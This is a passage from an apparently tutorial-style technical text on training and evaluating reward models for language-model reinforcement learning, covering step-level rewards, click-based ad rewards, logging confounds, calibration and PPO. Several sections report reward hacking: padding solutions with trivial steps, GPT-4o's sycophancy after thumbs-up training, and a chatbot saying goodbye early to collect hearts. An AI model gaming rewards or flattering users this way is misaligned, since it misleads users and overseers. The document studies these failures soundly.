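The step-level rewards did best in every comparison, but the outcome reward model alone achieved more than 60% of the gain in each. After PPO, using the step-level reward model to pick solutions to MATH problems was slightly less accurate than taking the most common answer (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang and colleagues thought the original reward model was no longer good enough to judge the improved policy.

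### How step-level models have fared since

Counting completions measures how likely a particular completer is to succeed, which can be a poor guide to whether the step is right, since a strong completer may repair a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a valid step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much this matters using ProcessBench, a benchmark where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracies on flawed and error-free solutions.

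A reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd data scored 28.9. On the hardest problems, it accepted 95% of the sound solutions but found the error in only 4% of the flawed ones. Training on a larger set of completion-based labels raised the score to 40.1. Training on labels from a language model that judged each step of the same solutions gave 46.5, and training on a smaller set of human labels gave 56.5.

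The ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of eight solutions. The model trained on the larger completion-based set came first, at 65.9% correct, and the one trained on human labels came last of the three, at 64.9%. None of them matched the 66.2% from taking the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test favors tolerance of bad reasoning, because it counts a flawed solution with the right answer as a success. The chance of success may be the better label for a developer who only wants right answers, but it is clearly worse for finding errors.

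Xie, Xu and colleagues found in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) that changing the completer changes the labels, and that a larger completer doesn't reliably improve them. They used a language model to detect completions that reached the right answer only by correcting the step in question, and stopped counting those as successes. This raised the reward model's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. Retraining the model several times, while replacing labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions, raised the score to 57.4.

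More recently, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without step labels in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. The model writes out its reasoning, marks each step and then predicts whether the solution is correct. They rewarded it only for the final prediction. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 85.2 on ProcessBench.

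| Labels used to train the reward model | Starting model | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd data | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.9 |
| Completions, 860,000 solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.1 |
| Language model's judgements, same solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.5 |
| Human step labels, 264,000 samples | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.5 |
| None, prompting only | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 |
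| Right or wrong outcome, 3,200 solutions | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.2 |

Part of the improvement comes from a better starting model, which scored 60.3 before this training. Training on outcome labels alone added the remaining 25 points. Older methods that also used only outcome labels, but produced scores without written reasoning, reached less than 30 with the same amount of data and a closely related model. The written reasoning therefore seems to matter a lot. It also makes each score slower to compute, which is a drawback because PPO needs a score for every rollout.

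Fan and colleagues support the method with a bound from information theory:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is how much information the written reasoning $Z$ gives about the true step labels $Y$, beyond what the model had worked out before writing, $R$. The right side contains the initial uncertainty about the outcome $D$, a term that grows with the model's error rate $P_e$, and the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known. If the outcome is initially as uncertain as a coin flip (1 bit), the model is wrong 5% of the time (0.29 bits), and the step labels fully determine the outcome (0 bits), the reasoning must contain at least 0.71 bits of information about the steps.

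The bound doesn't show that the model finds the right step, because reasoning that contained only the verdict "something is wrong" would already carry information about the steps and so satisfy it. The benchmark results are the evidence that it does. The bound's last term does help explain why the gain was smaller for agents that use tools, because a single bad step often doesn't decide the outcome for them. Their accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%.

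A reward model that finds errors well may not train a policy well. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained policies directly on combined step scores, and the scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. They got better results by using an answer checker wherever it could separate good solutions from bad, and step scores only when every sampled solution was wrong. This improved average accuracy by about 20% for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion.

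Step scores also give the policy an incentive to change the number of steps it writes. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average step score led to steadily longer solutions. A policy can raise this average by adding trivial but correct steps. Four such steps raise the average for a four-step solution with one error from 0.75 to 0.875. One remedy is to reward only the change in the estimated chance of success from one step to the next. These changes add up to the final estimate minus the initial one, regardless of the number of steps.

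*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that step rewards based on a language model's judgement, fixed rules or the policy's uncertainty did not help at any of three model sizes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps the reward model up to date by refitting it on the policy's rollouts.

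### Learning from clicks on advertisements

Most tasks have no correct answers to check against, but many leave a record of how people reacted. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) traces advertising's use of predicted click rates as a reinforcement learning reward back to 2019. The Meta study by Jiang and colleagues is much larger than most and measured the result in a randomised trial.

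Meta offers advertisers a tool in which a language model suggests alternatives to their ad text, and they choose which versions to run. Before this tool existed, many advertisers had used another Meta feature to test several handwritten texts with the same image, title and targeting. From these tests, Jiang and colleagues built about 7 million pairs of texts and ranked the two in each pair by click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click. They kept only English texts with at least 2,000 views.

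They also fitted a reward model to the raw click rates, but it was worse at ordering similar texts. As with easy and hard support tickets, a model can predict raw rates fairly well from the type of business while learning little about wording.

On pairs it had not trained on, the pairwise model picked the text with more clicks about 57% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Some of the errors must come from noise in the labels. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%. With 2,000 views each, the better text gets more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a model that always picked the text with the higher true rate would often disagree with the label.

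The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model already trained with SFT on rewritten advertisements. PPO tended to make its texts too long, so Jiang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward, in addition to the KL penalty. The texts still became repetitive or irrelevant if training went on too long, even though the reward kept rising. The team used a second reward model, fitted to a different part of the data, and a small set of human judgements to decide when to stop. They called the final model AdLlama.

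The trial ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model trained only with SFT. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, but not more advertisements.

This is good evidence that the reward model learned something useful despite its 57% accuracy. The size of the effect is less certain, since the standard error gives a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 13%. The trial also can't separate the effect of PPO from the effect of the click data, because the SFT model was not trained on click rates. SFT on only the most-clicked texts might have achieved part of the gain. Some of the gain may also have come from the extra variations, which gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose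 from.

### What goes wrong with logs

A log records how people responded to each output, but the people who saw one output may differ from those who saw another. This problem is *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both which output people see and how they respond. Jiang and colleagues held the image and targeting fixed, but the testing feature automatically optimised for the text that engaged people most, so people were not assigned to texts at random.

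Suppose an advertisement has 10,000 viewers who click often and 10,000 who rarely click. The system shows text A to 80% of the frequent clickers and 20% of the others, and it shows text B to everyone else.

| | Frequent clickers | Rare clickers | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 400 clicks from 8,000 (5%) | 20 from 2,000 (1%) | 4.2% |
| Text B | 120 clicks from 2,000 (6%) | 96 from 8,000 (1.2%) | 2.2% |

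Text B is better for both groups, yet text A would appear far ahead in the log. If the system recorded the chance of showing each text to each kind of viewer, the developer can correct the comparison by dividing every click by that chance. Text A then gets $400/0.8+20/0.2=600$ weighted clicks and text B gets $120/0.2+96/0.8=720$. Dividing these totals by all 20,000 viewers gives click rates of 3.0% and 3.6%, the same as if everyone had seen both texts. Without those records, the safest solution is to assign outputs at random.

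The support archive has a similar problem. If the most experienced agents handle the hardest tickets, their replies will fail more often, and the reward model may learn to give lower scores to replies written in their style.

A related problem is *selection*, which means that some outputs and reactions never enter the data. Advertisers choose which texts to test, so the reward model is trained only on ideas that someone thought worth paying for. The 2,000-view minimum may also remove weak texts that the testing feature stopped showing early. Most chatbot users never react to an answer, and those who don't could be satisfied or annoyed, or could have just left.

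Even with random assignment, a log may record the wrong outcome. Advertisers want sales, but sales were too sparse for Jiang and colleagues to use. If one click in 50 led to a sale, 2,000 views at a 3% click rate would yield about one sale. Clicks are more common, but an ad can get them with an appealing promise as well as with a good product. Murakami and colleagues describe a system that needed an extra reward term to stop it from writing attractive but false claims such as "free shipping".

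OpenAI had a more serious version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made the sycophancy worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

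The account doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs data, since OpenAI also altered how the model used memory and newer information. It explains more clearly why testing failed. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up rates, so it favoured the same agreeable answers as the reward. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It began a full rollback on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

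*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Random assignment would not have fixed this, because users did like the answers when they read them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI still considers the signal often useful and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

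A Meta study offers a cleaner comparison because its models were meant to differ only in the weight on user reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, fitted a classifier to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would mark an answer with a heart. They combined its score, weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, with scores from reward models for helpfulness and safety. They trained the policy on the best of four sampled answers instead of using PPO.

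| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The policy learned to say goodbye early, sometimes in every turn, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is confounding again, because the end of the conversation prompted both the goodbye and the heart. The policy also became more cheerful, which users may well have enjoyed, so the 28% rise in hearts probably reflects both a real preference and the early goodbyes. The rise is also small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 answers to 128.

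Before this training, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users across ten versions of the chatbot. But Han and colleagues had not trained any of those versions to win hearts, and a score that ranks ordinary models accurately can still mislead once a policy trains on it. The classifier also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal, and removing such examples from its training data helped only slightly.

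### Choosing the loss, the score and the failures

A pairwise loss is usually better when the data holds several outputs for the same input, because it removes differences between inputs. But it can't use inputs where every output succeeded or every output failed. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 46% of the prompts in MATH and on 83% of those in a harder set. A pointwise loss, which treats each output separately, can learn from these failures. It also suits the support archive, which has only one reply per ticket.

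If a developer has several outputs for each problem, keeping equal numbers of right and wrong solutions can make a pointwise loss behave more like a pairwise one. The problem alone then doesn't predict whether a solution is right, so the reward model has to use the solution itself. When measurements are noisy, as click rates are, dropping nearly tied pairs also helps. Murakami and colleagues mention a system that kept only pairs whose click rates differed by more than 10%. The disadvantage is that the reward model gets less training on the fine distinctions a good policy eventually needs.

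A pointwise model also leaves open which number to give PPO. In the earlier example, the reference model apologises 90% of the time and sends repair instructions 10% of the time, and these replies resolve the ticket with probability 0.3 and 0.8. With $\beta=1$, the choice of reward changes how often the optimal policy sends the instructions:

| Reward | Optimal rate of instructions |
|---|---|
| Probability, $p$ | 15% |
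| Log-probability, $\log p$ | 23% |
| Log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 51% |

With the reward in the middle row, $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\times p$, which is exactly the distribution of the reference model's successful replies. A log-odds reward pushes the policy harder and has no upper limit. Going from a probability of 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds but only 0.009 to the probability, so a policy can gain a lot of reward by making an already confident reward model slightly more confident.

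Another option is to score each rollout only relative to others for the same prompt, as GRPO does. In their version, Agrawal and colleagues credit each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. They prove that adding the same amount to all of a prompt's sums, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes nothing. A trick that raises all the sums equally therefore earns no reward. But a trick usually starts in only some of the rollouts. If half the rollouts include "bye" and this lifts their scores above the group average, training makes it more common. The comparison stops rewarding the trick only once every rollout uses it.

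The share of failures in the training data matters more for some of these scores than for others. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's answers received a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% of the training examples, which multiplies the odds of a heart by 111. If the reward is the log-odds, the optimal policy stays the same, as it did with unequal numbers of demonstrations and samples. If the reward is the probability, answers with true chances of 0.1% and 0.2% score 0.10 and 0.18. That gap is about 80 times larger than the original one, so a value of $\beta$ chosen for the original scale would be far too weak.

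The kinds of failures in the training data matter as well as their number. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on wrong solutions sampled from the same model it would later judge, so the training data contained the kinds of mistakes that model makes. The support archive contains only mistakes made by people. If agents never invent order numbers but the policy sometimes does, adding more old tickets won't teach the reward model to penalise invented numbers.

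## Testing the reward model before training a policy on it

The support firm can set aside 5,000 closed tickets, fit the reward model to the rest, and check how well its scores predict which of the 5,000 replies resolved the ticket. This measures accuracy on replies that people wrote, but during training the reward model will score the policy's replies, which may contain different mistakes and will keep changing. *No Free Checker* (Yu et al., 2026), a survey of automatic checkers for robots, warns that a checker's scores can match people's judgements of ordinary behaviour and still be wrong about the behaviour that training drives the policy towards. Good held-out accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that training will work, though poor accuracy is a good reason not to start.

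### Three measures of a reward model

A *best-of-n* test measures how often the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs for an input is a success. If single replies resolve 50% of tickets and the selected replies resolve 58%, the gain is 8 points. The gain depends on which inputs the developer counts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* that selecting among eight attempts with their reward model for coding agents beat random choice by 15.9 points, counting only the tasks where selection could change the result. If those were 40% of all tasks, the overall gain would be about 6 points.

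*AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose two reward models score four replies to the same ticket:

| Reply | Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair steps | Resolved | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Refund offer | Resolved | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Apology | Not resolved | 0.3 | 0.8 |
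| Link to the manual | Not resolved | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both models score the repair steps highest, so they do equally well at best-of-four. But Model 1 orders all four pairs of a success and a failure correctly, for an AUC of 1, while Model 2 orders only two correctly, for an AUC of 0.5. This matters in reinforcement learning because every rollout affects the policy, not just the best one. Training raises the probability of outputs that score better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Model 2's average score is 0.6, so training on its scores would make the apology more common and the refund offer rarer.

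*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the gap between scores and success rates. The developer sorts outputs into bins by score, usually ten, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $m$ by its number of outputs $n_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{average score}_m-\text{success rate}_m\big|$$

Suppose 60 of 100 replies score about 0.9 and 75% of them succeed, while the other 40 score about 0.2 and 20% of them succeed. The expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0=0.09$.

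A reward model can have a low ECE without distinguishing good outputs from bad ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that a model has an ECE of zero if it gives every output the overall success rate. They prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between each score and its outcome (1 or 0), which also penalises uninformative scores.

All of these measures except best-of-n can mislead if the developer pools outputs from different inputs. Suppose half the tickets are easy, with a 90% chance of being resolved whatever the reply, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A reward model that ignores the reply and scores easy tickets 0.9 and hard ones 0.1 has an AUC of 0.90, an ECE of zero and a good Brier score of 0.09. But the policy can't learn anything from a reward that depends only on the ticket. Computing AUC separately for each ticket and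 averaging would give 0.5 and reveal the problem. That requires several replies with known outcomes for each ticket, and the firm's archive has only one.

### Two reward models that selected equally well

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models for coding agents, which are language models that explore a software project, edit its files and run commands to fix a reported issue. The reward model reads the agent's whole trajectory, including the final code change, and answers YES or NO when asked whether the agent resolved the issue. The score is the probability the model assigns to YES. The labels came from running tests that fail before a correct fix and pass after it.

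Once trained, the reward model can score an attempt without running any code. It can also distinguish between two attempts that both pass or both fail. Shum and colleagues wanted such a model because tests show only whether an attempt passes or fails, and many of the available tests are too specific or even unrelated to the issue.

Researchers evaluated reward models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues, with 32 attempts at each. Selecting attempts with verifier A, an early version, raised the share of resolved issues by 4.7 points, and verifier B raised it by 4.5. But A's AUC was higher by 0.095, and its expected calibration error was a third of B's. B gave many failed attempts high scores and many successful ones low scores. A policy trained against A improved smoothly, but training against B became unstable and collapsed.

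This is strong evidence that best-of-n results alone are not enough to choose a reward model for reinforcement learning. It doesn't establish whether AUC or calibration made the difference, because A and B differed in both. Their training data also differed. Each was trained on 20,000 trajectories, but A's came from several policies and collections of issues and had two successes for every failure, while B's came from a single collection and had one success for every four failures.

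Shum and colleagues give a theoretical argument for each measure. A low AUC means that many pairs push the policy in the wrong direction, as with the apology and the refund offer. They also argue that a perfectly calibrated reward gives the same average update as the true outcomes. This doesn't follow, because a constant score equal to the success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives an average update of zero.

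Some calibration errors are also harmless. The algorithm in these experiments, like GRPO, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so adding 0.2 to every score or halving them all doesn't affect training. In *PRO-CUA* (2026), one reward model for computer-using agents gave an average reward of about 0.5 and another gave more than 0.7, yet the policies trained with them succeeded 36.8% and 36.6% of the time, respectively, up from 27.5%.

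Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a closer comparison, using two reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. On the policy's own maths solutions, the reward models had ECEs of 0.074 and 0.141, with similar AUCs of 0.956 and 0.943. The policies trained against them solved 76.8% and 75.5% of test problems, up from 72.2%. With one training run each, the difference could easily be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1 points). Agnihotri and Kapoor also work for the company that built the better-calibrated model. Still, nearly halving the calibration error made little difference when the ordering was already good, so poor ordering is the likelier cause of verifier B's collapse.

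Calibration matters more for PPO with a KL penalty, because the developer sets $\beta$ relative to the scale of the reward. But even then, good calibration isn't enough. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that a well-calibrated reward can be too sparse or noisy for control, and that an uncalibrated one can still be useful.

### How the training data affected the measures

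Shum and colleagues next varied the amount of data used to train the reward model. With more than 20,000 trajectories, selection generally improved when the model had more attempts to choose from. With fewer than 5,000, extra attempts could make selection worse, as happened when the school maths verifier of Cobbe and colleagues had too many solutions to choose from. Gains in selection levelled off after about 25,000 training trajectories, but calibration kept improving. The ECE fell from 0.481 with 500 examples to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

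They also varied the ratio of successes to failures while keeping the total fixed. The table shows results on attempts by two coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Flash resolves 51.6% of issues in a single attempt, and Max resolves 67.0%.

| Successes to failures | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Best of 32, Flash | Best of 32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
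| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The ratio had a large effect on calibration and a small one on AUC and selection, roughly as a change in the success rate would. Max's attempts succeed about twice as often as they fail, so their odds of success are 16 times those in the 1:8 training data. A reward model trained on that data will tend to give Max's attempts log-odds that are too low by about $\ln 16\approx2.8$. Adding a constant to the log-odds would correct much of this without retraining the model or changing the order of the scores. The match in success rates can't be the whole explanation, though, because 1:1 is closer than 2:1 to Flash's success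 rate and still gave a higher ECE.

Agnihotri and Kapoor make this kind of correction by multiplying the log-odds by one number and adding another. With both numbers fitted to maths answers, the ECE on code was 0.142. Refitting them on 100 labelled code answers reduced it to 0.090.

Training on a mixture of trajectories from several policies usually helped. For Flash, the mixture gave an AUC of 0.804, compared with 0.785 for Flash's own trajectories and 0.778 for trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4. It also gave the lowest ECE, 0.033. For Max, the mixture had the best AUC, but training on Max's own trajectories gave a slightly lower ECE (0.067 against 0.082) and slightly better selection (71.0% against 70.2%).

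The reward model's context window must be long enough to hold the whole output. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, one reward model could score only 12.5% of the trajectories. Raising the limit to 128,000 tokens let it score 99.5%, and the best-of-32 result rose from 67.4% to 73.0%.

### Training a policy with the finished model

Shum and colleagues trained the final reward model, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 trajectories. They used it to train a policy with GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that limits each update using the probability of the whole trajectory. Like GRPO, GSPO scores each attempt relative to others at the same issue, 16 in this case. They used no KL penalty.

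The combined reward was SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, plus 1 if the attempt passed the tests, 0 if it failed or −0.5 if it didn't finish. A passing attempt therefore never got a lower reward than a failing one, and the score mainly separated attempts with the same test result.

Training on test results alone produced a policy that resolved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and training on the combined reward produced one that resolved 54.8%. With SWE-RM alone, the policy improved faster early on but levelled off lower. Shum and colleagues attribute the fast start to the more detailed signal and the weaker finish to errors in the scores. They also tested the policies on four other benchmarks, and included one trained against a weaker reward model that had learned from only 5,000 trajectories:

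| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Weaker reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 issues, and Shum and colleagues had used the same benchmark to choose how to train the reward model. Smaller but consistent gains on the other four benchmarks make this gain more convincing. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had similar success in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* with a bounded bonus that separates attempts with the same test result. Their policy judges its own attempts, so they don't need to train a reward model.

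### Scores that are correct but too close together

A reward model can order every output correctly and still train a policy slowly. Suppose it scores the four support replies 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, in the right order. Its AUC is 1, but no reply is much better than average, so each update barely changes the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the policy's own outputs for an input:

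$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

They prove that raising the average reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average of this variance over the training prompts. If the four replies are equally likely, Model 1's scores have a variance of 0.082, while the bunched scores have a variance of 0.000125. The minimum training time is about nine times longer with the bunched scores. This is a lower bound, so the real slowdown could be larger.

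Multiplying every score by 20 would raise the variance, but with the same $\beta$ it would also make the KL penalty 20 times weaker relative to the reward. Razin and colleagues therefore put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, which spreads out bunched scores but also amplifies any noise in them.

The main experiment used RLOO, another relative of PPO, to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with a separate, high-quality reward model standing in for the true reward. Squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order produced a perfectly accurate reward model. The policy improved more slowly with this model than with models that correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of these imperfect models worked better than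 the true reward.

After one pass, the correlation with the true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. There were only a few reward models, and one was deliberately extreme, so the negative figure doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. In a second experiment, an inaccurate public reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the true reward.

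Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's outputs may give nearly identical scores to another's. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models and found that which one was best depended on the starting policy.

### Benchmark scores and PPO results

Public benchmarks test reward models independently of any particular policy. The original RewardBench became a poor guide as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than it predicted PPO results.

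Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of which have one good answer and three bad ones. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on other tests. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce weaker policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good ones, with averages close to the 60.3 of a model trained by DPO on the same preference data.

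However, results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts than PPO used. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own setup, instead of using the model itself. These reward models were trained on preference labels, but the advice probably applies to task data too, since no public benchmark contains the support firm's tickets.

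More recent work has improved predictions of training results only a little. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that ranking a bad output above a good one does little harm if the bad output still scores below the policy's average, because training will usually make it rarer. Across 13 reward models and four starting policies, their measure, which ignores such errors, usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users, the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results.

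Shang and colleagues also prove that a correct score can slow training. In their example, the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy produces the mediocre output far more often than the best one, training first concentrates on the mediocre output and stalls there. Wrongly scoring the mediocre output −1 gets the policy to the best output sooner. The effect of a scoring error can therefore depend on how often the policy produces each output, which a fixed benchmark doesn't measure.

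### A checklist before training

- **Hold out whole prompts.** All replies to a ticket should go on the same side of the split, along with near-duplicate tickets. Otherwise the reward model can do well by remembering which tickets were easy.

- **Hold out a source policy.** A developer with outputs from three models can fit the reward model to two and test it on the third. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), AUC on an unseen agent's trajectories averaged 0.795 after training on one other agent and 0.835 after training on two. It was about 0.86 when the training data included the tested agent. On unseen benchmarks, the trained model did no better than an untrained one, so a new kind of task needs its own test.

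- **Test on the starting policy's own samples.** They should answer the prompts that training will use. On problems that the policy mostly failed, Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward model gave an average score of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right. The support firm would have to send some of the policy's replies to customers. With 400 outcomes spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated reward model would show an ECE of about 0.05 by chance, so small differences mean little.

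- **Measure the spread within each prompt.** Reward variance needs only samples and scores, not labels. With labels, the developer can also count the prompts where some outputs succeed and others fail. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong in 57% of the groups, which left little for a better reward model to improve.

- **Repeat the test as the policy improves.** Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, describe a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Passing the first test also doesn't rule out that the policy will later learn to exploit the reward model.

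- **Check for length effects.** The developer can use length itself as the score and compute its AUC. If the reward model does barely better, it may have learned little else. Longer outputs aren't always a bad sign, however. Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy went from 837 to 1,056 tokens per solution, but a policy trained on the answer key reached 1,049, so the extra length was probably useful reasoning.

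- **Check for format effects.** The developer can rewrite outputs without changing their meaning and see whether the scores change. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared after rephrasing. The labels need the same check. Four common setups for checking maths answers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent ways to write the correct answer. A reward model fitted to such labels can learn the checker's formatting rules, and a held-out test that uses the same checker will count this as accuracy.

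## Running PPO against a fixed reward model

Once the reward model passes its tests, the support firm freezes it and starts PPO. In each cycle, PPO makes replies that scored better than expected more likely. The expected score changes as the policy changes, so PPO trains another model to estimate it.

### The four models in memory

| Model | What it computes | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the replies and gives each token's probability | Yes |
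| Reference model | The probability the starting model would give each token of the same reply | No |
| Reward model | One score for the finished reply | No |
| Value model | At each token, the reward still to come | Yes |

The value model, or *critic*, is a language model with an output layer that returns a number. It is usually about as large as the policy, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. To train their 6.9-billion-parameter policy, they had to move the reference and reward models out of GPU memory.

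Some rewards can be computed without a separate reward model. Self-Rewarding PPO uses the SFT model and its base model instead. If the SFT model is also the reference, training still uses four models: the policy, the value model, the SFT model and the base model.

### From a ticket to an advantage

The firm draws a batch of tickets and the policy writes a reply to each. Suppose one reply has three tokens: "Restart", "router" and an end-of-text marker. The training code stores the probability that the policy gave each token, because the update uses it later.

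The reward model reads the ticket and the finished reply and returns a score of 2.0. If the score is the log-odds from the firm's yes-or-no classifier, it corresponds to an 88% chance that the reply resolves the ticket.

The code then applies the KL penalty. For each token, it computes the log-ratio, which is the log of the policy's probability minus the log of the reference model's, and subtracts $\beta$ times this from the reward. The three log-ratios here sum to $3+1+1=5$, so the policy is $e^5\approx148$ times as likely as the reference model to write this reply. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.5 and the penalised reward is $2.0-0.5=1.5$. A single token's log-ratio can be negative, which raises the reward slightly, but the sum averaged over the policy's own replies is the KL divergence, which can't be negative.

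The value model had predicted a reward of 1.0 before the reply began. The *advantage*, which measures how much better the result was than expected, is $1.5-1.0=0.5$.

That treats the reply as one action. PPO usually gives each token its own advantage, using the value model's predictions along the way. Let $r_t$ be the reward at token $t$ after the penalty, with the score added at the last token, and let $V(s_t)$ be the predicted future reward given the text before that token. The *temporal-difference error* compares two successive predictions:

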